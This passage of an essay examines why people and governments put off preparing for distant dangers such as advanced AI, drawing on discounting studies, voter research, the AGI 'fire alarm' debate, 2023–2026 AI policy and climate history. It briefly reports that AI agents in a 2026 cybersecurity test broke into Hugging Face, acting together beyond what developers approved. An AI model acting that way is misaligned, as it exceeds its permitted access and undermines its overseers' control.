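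Two further tests supported the same conclusion. In decisions that people felt sure about and repeated consistently, impatience declined only a tenth as steeply as in the rest. Enke and colleagues therefore attribute at least 90% of the decline to errors. The decline also became steeper when they made the task harder by writing amounts or dates as algebra and setting a 25-second time limit.

Some present bias remained. When the economists pushed both payments back by four or six months, yearly impatience fell by three or four points, and this effect was no larger among people unsure of their answers. The effect was much smaller than the bias economists would infer from the shape of the curve. That method gives a β of 0.85 even in the version without delays, where present bias was impossible.

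Enke and Graeber's *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* found that people who are unsure how to decide treat different delays as partly alike. Someone who hears that AGI is now expected in 15 years instead of 30 has to combine the new date with a probability, a lead time and the size of the harm, which is much harder than valuing a delayed $50. They may respond weakly because they can't work out how much the change matters, even if they care a great deal about it. In the same research, people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. A calculated date for starting to act might therefore help them more than another forecast.

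The experiments used personal sums of money and delays of at most seven years, and the payments for the longest delays were hypothetical. They show that errors can make people respond less to dates, but they don't establish how much of the public's response to AI forecasts comes from such errors.

### When declining weights make sense

A person can also have good reasons to use a hyperbolic curve. Suppose a reward disappears if something goes wrong before it arrives, and the hazard rate (the chance of this happening in a given year if it hasn't already) is constant and known. The chance that the reward survives then falls exponentially, so it makes sense to discount it exponentially. *Hyperbolic discounting* (Said, 2018) explains how Sozou extended this argument in 1998 to the more common case of an unknown hazard rate.

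A project might have either a 1% or a 20% chance of collapsing each year, with both equally likely. Its chance of collapsing in the first year is then 10.5%. If it lasts 29 years, its yearly risk is almost certainly the lower one, so its chance of collapsing in the 30th year is about 1%. A planner who knows this in advance should discount the first year heavily and the 30th very little.

Sozou spread the probability over all possible hazard rates *λ*, with low rates more likely than high ones and an average of *k*. Averaging the exponential curves gives exactly the hyperbolic formula:

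∫ (1/*k*) *e*^(−*λ*/*k*) × *e*^(−*λD*) d*λ* = 1 / (1 + *kD*), for *λ* from zero to infinity

The curve with *k* = 0.1 would suit someone whose average estimate of the hazard is 10% a year. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* reports some evidence that people think this way. In its experiments, people's estimates of their chance of receiving a reward fell hyperbolically with the delay, and those whose estimates fell faster also discounted more.

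Sozou's argument justifies giving less weight to later outcomes, but it does not justify abandoning a plan. A person who reasons this way expects to become more confident if the project survives and has already allowed for that, so they will still want to pay on the agreed date unless they have learned something unexpected.

For AI, the hazard might be that a safety organisation collapses, or another catastrophe happens, before the organisation's work produces results. Planners have to be careful not to count the same risk twice. If a forecast has already reduced a measure's value to account for a 20% chance that AI arrives too soon, a further reduction because "the future is uncertain" would count that risk again.

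### Whether a later death matters less

Money is worth less later for reasons that do not apply to lives. A dollar invested at 3% above inflation grows to $2.43 in 30 years, and people who will be richer by then will gain less from an extra dollar. But a person killed by AI in 2056 would lose as much as a person of the same age killed in 2031. Discounting deaths at 3% a year treats the later death as only 48% as bad. At the same rate, one death today is worse than two million deaths 500 years from now, which few people would defend.

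One objection to giving every generation equal weight is that it could require people now to give up almost everything for the far larger number who may live later. Another is that people may care more about those close to them. Both objections concern how much the living owe to distant generations, which is central to the dispute over climate policy between the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus. Neither is a strong objection when the danger is 30 years away, because most of the people it would kill are probably already alive, many of them children.

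The chance that no one will be alive to benefit is a better reason for discounting. In Growiec and Prettner's calculations, a planner who gives all generations equal weight, with a constant population, discounts only for the chance of human extinction. If that chance is 0.1% a year, preventing a harm in 5 years is worth 2.5% more than preventing the same harm in 30. The two harms therefore deserve nearly equal weight on ethical grounds alone, and the difference in their urgency has to come from lead times.

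*Changing How We Discount to Make Public Policy More Responsive* (Axtell and McRae, 2006) argues that governments should use hyperbolic discount curves, especially for benefits other than money, because that is how citizens discount. The proposal has democratic appeal, but it assumes that these curves show what citizens want. If Enke and colleagues are right, a government that copied them would largely be copying its citizens' arithmetic mistakes. Future citizens would also have no say in the rate.

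### Whether extinction risk weakens the case for preventing it

Growiec and Prettner argue that a society that learns of a higher extinction risk should become more impatient and less willing to invest in the future, including in measures to prevent extinction. People who care about their descendants need not discount much for their own death, because their descendants can outlive them. But nobody's descendants survive extinction, so everyone should discount for that risk. Growiec and Prettner suggest that this helps to explain why people spend so little on risks from climate change, pandemics and AI.

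Their own formulas allow a test. If the annual chance of extinction is *M* and population and living standards stay constant, humanity's expected future is worth 1/*M* years of present well-being. The table compares two levels of risk.

| | Risk of 1% a year | Risk of 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected future with no prevention | 100 years | 50 years |
| Gain from cutting the yearly risk by 0.1 points for good | 11 years | 2.6 years |
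| Gain from halving the yearly risk for good | 100 years | 50 years |

The argument is right that when the risk is permanent, each gain from prevention is smaller in the more dangerous world, because humanity has less of a future to save. Even so, a measure that added 2.6 years of everyone's well-being would be worth far more than any government now spends on prevention. Someone who believes the risk is zero has no reason to pay for prevention, so accepting that the risk exists can only strengthen their incentive.

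This last point also undermines the explanation for today's low spending. Growiec and Prettner themselves say that politicians behave as if the risk were about zero. People who don't acknowledge a risk can't have become more impatient because of it.

The result also depends on the danger continuing at the same level forever. Many people who worry about AI expect a single dangerous period around the arrival of very capable systems. Suppose the yearly risk afterwards is 0.1%, so that humanity, if it survives the period, can expect to last another 1,000 years. Halving a one-off risk of 1% then adds about 5 years to humanity's expected future, while halving a one-off risk of 10% adds about 50, so the greater danger gives ten times as much reason to act.

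Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, for measures that people believe will lower the risk. That exception covers every measure anyone would seriously propose for preventing extinction. Their mechanism is more plausible for pensions, education and other investments that bring benefits late and do not reduce the risk. They present no data on whether people who come to believe in an extinction risk become more impatient.

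The model also distinguishes a high yearly risk of extinction from a near date. If everyone knows when extinction will come, people's discount rate depends only on their own chance of dying first, so moving the date from 30 years away to 5 does not change the rate. Even a purely selfish person would have reason to care about both dates. By the model's formulas, someone with a 2% chance of dying each year would lose about 44 expected years of life if extinction came in 5 years, and about 27 if it came in 30.

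### Abstraction, deadlines and the calendar

Discounting does not produce a cut-off, but other psychological accounts of how people think about time might explain one. The best known, construal level theory, holds that people think about distant events more abstractly than near ones. A year before a friend's wedding they think about love and celebration, and the day before they think about what to wear and how to get there. Similarly, people might think about a catastrophe in 2056 only in the abstract, but think about practical steps if it were expected in 2031.

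Recent replications have cast serious doubt on construal level theory. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, tested it on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. The original experiment on distance in time had found that it affected how abstractly people described actions by 0.92 standard deviations. The replication, with 2,941 people, found an effect of 0.08. Distance in space and low probability had no clear effect. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference presentation, reports that 19 of 20 randomly selected studies, with 6,513 participants in all, failed to replicate. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that a vivid story can still make a risk feel closer, but there is little reason to think that a distant date makes people think much more abstractly.

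Deadlines have a better-supported effect. *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, Yang and Hsee, 2018) found in five experiments that people choose tasks with short time limits over tasks that pay more. In one, described in the Press Herald, 124 people chose between writing one product review for three chocolates and another for five. Almost everyone chose five. When a second group heard that the three-chocolate task was available for only 10 minutes and the other for 24 hours, 31% chose the smaller reward. Follow-up experiments with money gave similar results.

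The effect was stronger in people who felt busy. It shrank when the researchers reminded people of the rewards as they chose, according to *People tend to choose impractical and ineffective approaches to tasks and deadlines* (Ercolano, 2018). A busy official could similarly answer today's letters and never get to the plan for advanced AI, whether the danger was 5 or 30 years off, because neither date would create a deadline this week. The stakes in the study were tiny, though, and more than two-thirds of people still chose the better reward.

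Ercolano also describes work by Zhu and other colleagues on distant deadlines. People who had longer to plan for retirement or organise a party thought the task was harder, even when the deadline had nothing to do with its difficulty. They set aside more time and money for it, but the researchers warn that people may also procrastinate or give up when a task seems harder. The effect was weaker for tasks with clear procedures, and preparation for advanced AI mostly lacks such procedures.

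Research on calendars provides the closest match to a cut-off. Tu and Soman (2012), in *The Effect of Duration Markers on the Decision to Commence a Task*, offered 295 Indian farmers a savings account that would add 20% to their deposits if they saved 5,000 rupees within six months. Farmers who heard the offer in June had a deadline in December, and those who heard it in July had one in January. About 31% of the June group opened an account immediately, compared with 8% of the July group. By the deadline, 28% of the June group and 4.5% of the July group had opened and funded one, according to Pacific Standard's *Your Deadline Is Now*.

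The two groups heard the offer in different months, so the season might explain part of the gap. A follow-up with 100 students avoids most of this problem. Each student imagined having five days to finish a four-hour job and rated when they would start, from 1 (definitely now) to 9 (definitely later).

| Today's date | Deadline | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | 29 April | 3.6 |
| 25 April | 30 April | 3.8 |
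| 26 April | 1 May | 6.1 |
| 27 April | 2 May | 6.1 |

Although the time available never changed, people were much less willing to start once the deadline moved into May, and their willingness hardly varied on either side of that boundary. A smooth discounting curve can't produce this pattern, but sorting dates into "now" and "later" would. People who sort dates this way would also make both of the errors that a fixed 20-year horizon causes. *Next Week, Next Month, Next Year* reports that people also prefer to start on a day just after such a boundary. Someone in December may therefore put off a task until January even when its deadline is close.

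Tu and Soman found that the boundary mattered only for people's own affairs. A dental appointment four days away felt more distant if it fell in the following week, but not if it was someone else's appointment. People who see AI risk as a problem for governments or companies might not respond to the calendar in this way. The tests also covered delays of six months at most. If decades work like months, moving a forecast from 2031 to 2029 would do more to get people started than moving it from 2039 to 2031.

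## Why institutions put off distant risks

Governments, universities and funders can put off preparing for a danger even when the people in them understand when it might arrive and how long preparation takes. An official who starts a ten-year programme has to find the money now, and someone else will probably be in office when it produces results. The official may also lose more by warning of a danger that doesn't arrive than by staying silent about one that does.

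### Votes for relief and votes for preparedness

Officials would have a reason to prepare early if voters rewarded them for it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters do. They compared disaster damage and federal spending in the country's 3,141 counties with the votes in five presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004. The spending included relief after disasters, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood protection and planning for earthquakes. They adjusted for national swings and compared each county with itself over time, so that its usual loyalties could not explain the results.

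The president's party gained votes in counties that received more relief, but spending on preparedness brought no detectable gain. Federal spending also favored relief. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, while disasters did $16.5 billion of damage a year.

Preparedness was nevertheless a bargain. Healy and Malhotra estimated that an extra 1% of preparedness spending over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the following cycle by $49.4 million:

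damage avoided per dollar = 49.4 / 6.7 = about $7

Flood defences keep working after that, so they put the total benefit at about $15 per dollar spent, allowing for 4% interest and 6% wear a year. These estimates are very uncertain. The benefit in the single cycle could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar, and they note that the next project funded might achieve less than the average one. But even a $1.60 benefit would more than repay the spending, and a government would need to look only one term ahead to take it into account.

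Impatience is one of several explanations Healy and Malhotra consider for why voters reward disaster relief but not prevention. A relief cheque goes to a particular person, while everyone behind a flood wall shares its benefit. Journalists cover rescues more than drainage. Nobody can see the damage that a flood wall prevented, and a project may prove its worth only after the president who paid for it has left office. But voters also did not reward projects that started and finished within a single presidential term, which suggests that delay is not the only reason.

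Work on AI safety has the same difficulty in an extreme form. If a safeguard prevents a loss of control, the public sees nothing unusual, and that success would be just as hard to see if the forecast date were closer.

Voters may care more about preparedness than the election results suggest. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, ran a survey experiment with state legislators and the public, and found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a 2035 Initiative policy brief on the same research, reports that legislators typically believe voters care more about relief. If that is right, some politicians neglect preparedness because they have misjudged their voters. The survey result is still compatible with the election results, because a survey draws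 people's attention to preparedness and lets them support it without having to give anything up for it, whereas at an election they may not know that any preparing took place.

### Doubt that the benefits will arrive

Even a patient voter can have a good reason to oppose a long-term programme. Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews tested how the timing of a policy's benefits affects support for it, using an experiment in a nationally representative online survey of Americans that they first described in *Does Timing Matter?*. People gave less weight to later benefits, but in *Why do citizens discount the future?* (2012), Jacobs and Matthews traced much of this to uncertainty about the long term and found little sign of simple impatience. People doubted that the policy would work as promised over many years and that later politicians would keep to it.

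Voters who doubt that a programme will last can look impatient even if they are not. Suppose a programme costs each taxpayer $100 now and will be worth $250 to each of them in 20 years, after five elections. A voter who does not discount the future thinks there is a 20% chance at each election that a new government will cancel it. The programme's chance of surviving is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the voter expects a benefit of $82 and opposes it. If the chance of cancellation were 10% at each election, the expected benefit would be $148 and the same voter would support it.

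A programme that is harder to cancel might win this voter's support, but telling them to care more about the future would not. Jacobs and Matthews (2017), in *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context*, argue that support for public investment depends on whether people believe the institutions in charge will deliver it. A safety agency with its own protected funding might therefore attract more support than one promised the same sum year by year.

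That research concerned ordinary public investment, and people may reason differently about catastrophes. If they reason the same way, an earlier forecast date should increase support, because fewer governments would have the chance to cancel the programme before it became useful. With only one election before that date, the expected benefit in the example is $200. Doubt about whether a programme will survive would therefore make concern depend on the forecast date, whereas the invisibility of successful prevention would not.

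### Grants, careers and failed warnings

Much research takes longer than the grants that fund it. A typical grant lasts three to five years, and the next application usually has to show results from the last grant. Founding a field takes about ten years, so a project on four-year grants needs two renewals. If each renewal has a 50% chance of success, only one in four such projects will get the money to finish, even if every funder agrees that the whole project is worth doing. A young researcher who needs publications to get a permanent job has even less reason to start such a project.

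Elected officials may leave office before their policies take effect. The US elects its House of Representatives every two years and its president every four. A law that a president signs in the third year of a term may take effect under a successor, who can take the credit or repeal it. Civil servants can stay longer, but they need ministers' approval to spend money.

Officials who warn of an uncertain risk can lose credibility even when their warnings are correct. Suppose an official correctly judges that there is a 20% chance of dangerous AI within five years and asks for money to prepare. Four times out of five, the five years will pass without it and the official will seem to have been wrong. If the chance is the same in each of the next two five-year periods and the official repeats the warning each time, there is about an even chance (0.8³ ≈ 51%) that the official will seem wrong all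 three times. Colleagues may well stop listening before then.

Someone who stays silent about a danger takes less personal risk than someone who warns of it. If the danger arrives, nearly everyone else will have missed it too, so the blame is widely shared, whereas the blame for a false alarm falls on the person who raised it. Institutions could reduce the penalty for false alarms by asking officials for probabilities and judging them over many forecasts, but warnings about advanced AI are too few, and their dates too distant, for such a record to build up quickly.

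### Whether AI will have a fire alarm

If people hesitate because they fear looking foolish, they may wait for a signal that makes it respectable to act. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that this signal will never come. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. If students in groups of three had each been as likely to report it, whatever the others did, at least one would have done so in more than 98% of groups. Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups. Students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it 10% of the time.

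Yudkowsky thinks each student was trying to look calm while checking how the others reacted, and saw only other people looking calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it lets people leave without looking foolish, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it.

Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect no equivalent of a fire alarm for AGI. Experts often fail to foresee what they are about to achieve. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and helped to build a working aeroplane two years later. People also respond to each success in AI by saying that the task was easier than it looked, as they did when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. Sceptical researchers said they would be convinced by signs such as knowing how to build AGI with their present tools, but those signs would come only when AGI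 was nearly finished. Yudkowsky expected people to keep disagreeing until the last months.

One commenter compared waiting for AGI to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 just before the final roll. On this view, a person can be right to feel no closer to AGI until it arrives, so a lack of warning would be an ordinary result of uncertainty rather than a lack of courage.

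Katja Grace (2021), lead author of the surveys of AI researchers, agreed that embarrassment makes people less cautious but denied that they need an alarm. Alarms do not reliably make people leave even in fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm companions stayed in their seats while an alarm rang. She thinks alarms work partly by waking people up and partly because somebody in authority has already decided that everyone must leave.

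She argues that concern usually grows in steps. One person asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another goes to look, and each makes it a little easier for the next to speak. A few scientists raised concerns about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, despite opposition, before scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss precautions. People were also investigating whether certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer well before a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences supported that theory and national bans followed.

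Grace also questioned whether the groups in the smoke experiment were making a mistake. There was no fire, and many participants said afterwards that they had taken the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Three people who all see an ambiguous sign may have better reason to stay put than one person alone.

Events since then give some support to both Yudkowsky and Grace. One of the signs on Yudkowsky's list was an AI that seemed smart in conversation. A later commenter noted that ChatGPT already did, yet people still disagree about how near AGI is. But well-known researchers now publicly give dates within a few years, and no single event had to settle the matter first, which fits Grace's gradual process better. Yudkowsky allowed that short forecasts might become respectable shortly before the end, so the two accounts differ mainly on how much time would be left.

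The time it takes for concern to grow counts toward a measure's lead time. If it takes ten years for enough people to agree that a law is necessary, and five more to pass it and put it into force, the lead time is 15 years. On Ord's forecast, such a law would more likely than not come too late.

### Governments' attention from 2023 to 2026

Governments began to discuss catastrophic risks from AI together in November 2023, at a summit Britain held at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test these models.

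By the next big summit, in Paris in February 2025, attention had moved away from safety. France announced €109 billion of investment in AI, and the US vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The final statement concentrated on access, sustainability and jobs, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety a few weeks earlier.

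Attention returned in the second half of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 July, House members proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and incident reports from the largest developers. The bill probably came too soon after the break-in to have been caused by it. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the sponsors said they wanted regulation to keep up with AI and to prevent a patchwork of state laws.

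The pressure increased in September 2026, when current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Their warnings revived several existing bills, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to evaluate AI systems. They had introduced it in September 2025, ten months before the break-in, but now wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubts.

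In the same week, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, warned against smothering American innovation. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. According to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Senate had three proposals of its own, including a ban on superintelligence, but no timetable for voting on any of them. The House then left for a six-week recess that ran past the November elections.

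The White House acted next, at first mostly by changing terminology. On 29 September, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Vance preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, Robles reported (*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

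By 4 December, less than three months after the president dismissed the danger, this body had given leading developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) also describes the administration as already, in effect, approving advanced models before their release.

France also returned to safety in November, when President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call. Six countries and ten companies signed it, but the United States and China did not. In the text, which the Dutch government published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories accept that no state or company can manage the risks alone. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and ways to shut systems down, but set no deadlines. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported a complaint from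 the French safety group CeSIA that the call has no means of enforcement.

| | Forecasts | Events | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Metaculus median for AGI: 2039 | ChatGPT's first year, public warnings by researchers | Declaration on catastrophic harm, new testing institutes |
| February 2025 | Metaculus median for 2025: 2031 | New US president, competition for investment | Summit turns to opportunity and investment |
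| July to December 2026 | Some forecasters expect AI that can replace AI researchers in 2027 | Hugging Face break-in, employees' warnings, US elections | New bills, Paris Call, deadline for outside auditors |

Governments paid less attention to AI risk between 2023 and 2025, even though the Metaculus date moved eight years closer. A new American government and the contest for investment explain this better than a belief that catastrophe had become less likely. Such a belief might have been a good reason, and AI researchers' average estimate of an extremely bad outcome did drop from 14% to 9%. But that drop had already happened by the autumn of the Bletchley summit, before governments' attention fell.

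The causes are harder to separate in 2026, because forecasts, incidents and politics all changed within a few months. The order of events helps somewhat, since Congress's surge of interest came in September, before the METR findings and the very short forecasts of November. Hawley and Blumenthal cited the rogue agents rather than a new forecast date. Forecasts may still have mattered indirectly, since the employees who spoke out had presumably seen how fast their companies' systems were improving.

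Incidents seem to have given politicians a reason to press for bills that already existed, and party politics then determined how far those bills went. Solender notes that the parties in Congress cooperate most often after a crisis, citing the large spending bills that followed the Covid pandemic. This pattern of acting after an incident also resembles the preference for relief in Healy and Malhotra's results, because officials respond to harm that voters have seen.

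Reacting to an incident can be reasonable. The break-in was evidence that AI agents could work together on something their developers had not approved. But two senators thought it had settled the question and the president did not, so it was not a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense. Relying on incidents is also risky, because it works only for dangers that first appear in a small, survivable form and leaves no time to prepare for the rest.

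### When waiting is sound

Some institutional delay protects people from bad rules. A legislator who writes detailed requirements years in advance has as much trouble predicting what will be needed as a researcher does, and a law is harder to abandon than a research project. The first draft of the EU's AI Act, for example, had no rules for the general-purpose models that soon became the main concern.

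Thresholds are especially likely to become outdated. Suppose a law covers only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing, and better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year. After three years, developers could build an equally capable model with an eighth of the computing, and the law would not cover it. The law might still burden a large but harmless system. This partly supports Johnson's worry about innovation, because a company has to follow a badly aimed rule even if it makes no one safer.

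This is a good argument for leaving technical details until later, but a weaker one against creating a regulator, hiring people who understand the systems or requiring companies to report incidents. These steps would remain useful if the technology changed, and officials would learn from the incident reports which detailed rules to write.

Hashim and colleagues consider the draft SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three main bills now before Congress. It would let the commerce secretary order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most other measures would wait 18 months. Government experts would set the safety standards, so Congress would not have to write them into the law. Hashim calls the delay the bill's biggest problem. On Ord's forecast, there is less than a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives in those 18 months, and better standards might be worth that risk. On Christiano's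 forecast, the chance is at least a third if development does not slow down, and only exceptionally good standards would justify the wait. The time Congress needs to pass the bill would add to the delay.

Grace's account of fire alarms suggests another benefit of starting early. People write evacuation rules long before any fire, when caution does not make them look frightened, and those who later follow the rules need not look frightened either. A government could similarly decide in advance which test results would require a developer to stop, so officials would not have to risk their reputations by calling for a halt during a crisis. But the tests would have to stay relevant as the technology changed, and a later government could drop the rule when it became inconvenient.

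Yudkowsky proposed a way to tell a reasoned delay from procrastination. If aliens were due to land in 30 years, he wrote, anyone who planned to do nothing today should be able to produce a schedule of what should start and when. The 18-month wait in the SAFE AI Act comes with such a schedule. By contrast, the Senate had three proposals in September but had not set a date to vote on any of them.

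## What climate policy shows about waiting

Governments have been deciding whether to wait on climate change since the 1970s, long enough to compare their reasons with what happened. Scientists were warning of a danger decades away, and replacing the world's energy supply would take decades too. Governments usually justified delay at first by saying that the science was uncertain, and later by saying that cuts would cost too much or that other countries should go first.

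### Research now, cuts later

The National Academies' *Energy and Climate* (1977) gave an early estimate that replacing fossil fuels would take 50 years. The National Research Council, which organised the study, wanted "a lively sense of urgency" about research, without panic or complacency.

Two years later the White House asked how reliable the climate forecasts were. In *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), Charney, Arakawa and colleagues estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the world by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. They thought the oceans might absorb enough heat to delay the warming by several decades, so people might get no warning until a large change was inevitable. In the foreword, the meteorologist Verner Suomi cautioned that a wait-and-see policy could mean waiting too long.

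Charney and colleagues also forecast that carbon dioxide would double by about 2030 if fossil fuel use kept growing by 4% a year. Growth of 2% would delay the doubling by 15 to 20 years, and no growth would delay it until well into the 22nd century. In the fastest forecast, the doubling was 51 years away and the remedy would take 50, leaving one year to spare. This calculation is rough, because harm does not begin on the day carbon dioxide doubles, but it shows that even when a risk is decades away, there can be little time to delay action.

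To reduce American dependence on Middle Eastern oil, President Carter proposed an $88 billion programme to make liquid fuel from coal and shale. The geophysicist Gordon MacDonald urged the government to study the long-term consequences before it committed so much money. Congress approved a programme in 1980 and asked the National Academy of Sciences for a full study of carbon dioxide. A preliminary panel under the economist Thomas Schelling said it could not answer most of the policy questions, but added, "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop."

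The full study, the National Academy of Sciences' *Changing Climate*, came out in October 1983. The committee recommended more research, including on alternative fuels, but no early change in energy policy. *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010) explains how it reached that position. William Nordhaus, an economist on the committee, projected that carbon dioxide would not double until around 2070. Other members could not yet detect a human effect in the temperature record, expected the sea to rise by about 70 centimetres in a century, and thought American farmers could adapt. Each finding postponed the date by which governments would have to choose.

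There was also no obvious remedy. That same month, the US Environmental Protection Agency calculated that even a complete ban on coal and shale oil from 2000 would leave 3.5°C of warming by 2100, instead of 5°C, and it judged such a ban politically impossible.

Historians disagree about the committee's motives. Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued in 2008 that its chairman, William Nierenberg, had played down the other scientists' concerns. Nierenberg's son, the lead author on the 2010 reply, is not a neutral judge, but he and his co-authors quote minutes and reviews from the time. All but two of the outside reviewers thought the committee had struck about the right balance.

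If carbon dioxide was going to double by 2070 and the remedy would take 50 years, the slack in 1983 was 37 years. Waiting was therefore defensible if the government used the time to prepare, but federal spending on energy research fell by more than half in real terms during the 1980s. Schelling's panel was also too hopeful about how soon research would reduce the uncertainty. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments, still estimated the warming from a doubling at 1.5–4.5°C, and it narrowed the range to 2.5–4°C only in 2021. By then the amount of carbon dioxide in the air had risen by nearly a quarter since Charney's study.

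The committee itself had argued, in work published by the National Academy of Sciences, that policy should weigh the full range of outcomes by their likelihood and not follow the best guess alone. That was a reason not to rely on the 2070 date. A government that took this approach would have asked what it could do cheaply in case the doubling came sooner.

### From Hansen to the 2026 emissions report

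In June 1988, during a severe American drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% confident the recent warming was not chance variation, and he linked it to greenhouse gases. Many of his colleagues thought he had gone too far, and in 1990 the IPCC still expected unequivocal detection of greenhouse warming to take a decade or more. Governments had set up the IPCC a few months after his testimony. *A Personal Perspective on the Public Policy Implications of the Charney Report* traces the panel's origins to Charney's study and others of that period. A conference in Toronto proposed cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2005, but governments were free to ignore the proposal and mostly did.

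Scientists knew more by the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. The National Academies' *Climate Change Policy* warned that continued emissions could make the planet warmer than at any time in human experience, though scientists did not know how fast it would warm or how each region would fare. At the summit, governments signed a convention in which they agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Rich countries also accepted an aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The United States had opposed binding targets, so countries faced no penalty for missing the aim. American emissions in 2000 were more than 10% above their 1990 level.

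By 1995 the IPCC had concluded that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence" on the climate. This weakened the argument that the science was too uncertain to justify binding cuts, and American opponents of such cuts relied more on cost and fairness. An industry group, the Global Climate Coalition, had lobbied against binding cuts since 1989. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. It opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would require cuts from rich countries without new commitments from developing ones for the same period. That December, negotiators in Kyoto agreed on cuts for rich countries alone. President Clinton's government signed the treaty but never sent it to the Senate.

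The fairness argument had some basis, since emissions in developing countries were growing fast and cuts in rich countries alone could not solve the problem. But rich countries had released most of the carbon dioxide already in the air, and a rule that everyone must start together lets the most reluctant country set the date.

Negotiators avoided this difficulty in the 2015 Paris Agreement by letting each country choose its own target and asking it to submit a new one every five years. They agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The United States left the agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

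Each year, the UN Environment Programme compares these pledges with what the temperature goals require. Its latest summary, in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), describes a long period above 1.5°C as "imminent and unavoidable". Policies now in force lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100. Countries' pledges would lead to 2.6°C, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026).

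Even so, the decade since the Paris Agreement brought some progress. PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) notes that projected warming was 3–3.5°C when countries signed it. Solar and wind power have also spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasters expected.

### The economic case for waiting and the reply

Some economists defended late cuts as the cheaper way to reach the same goal. In *Economic and Environmental Choices in the Stabilization of Atmospheric CO2 Concentrations*, Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996) accepted that the world should eventually hold carbon dioxide at a fixed level. They argued that many emissions paths lead to any given level, because the level depends mainly on total emissions over many decades. A country can therefore cut less now if it cuts more later.

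They gave several reasons for cutting emissions later. Money not yet spent on cuts can earn a return. If avoiding a tonne of carbon costs $50 whenever it happens, and investments earn 5% a year, then $19 set aside today will pay for the same cut in 20 years. Power stations, buildings and vehicles last for decades, so replacing them with cleaner ones as they wear out costs much less than scrapping them early. Clean technology should also become cheaper. Finally, oceans and plants have longer to absorb carbon dioxide emitted early, so permitted total emissions are slightly larger.

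Wigley and his colleagues said that this was not an argument for doing nothing. A power station ordered in 1996 would still be running when the steep cuts were due, so new investment had to become cleaner well before then. Better technology would also not appear unless somebody paid to develop it. A politician who cited them to justify waiting while cutting research budgets was ignoring part of their plan.

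Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997) replied in *Influence of Socioeconomic Inertia and Uncertainty on Optimal CO2-Emission Abatement*. They thought most economic models understated the cost of changing an energy system quickly. They also pointed out that nobody yet knew what level of carbon dioxide would be safe.

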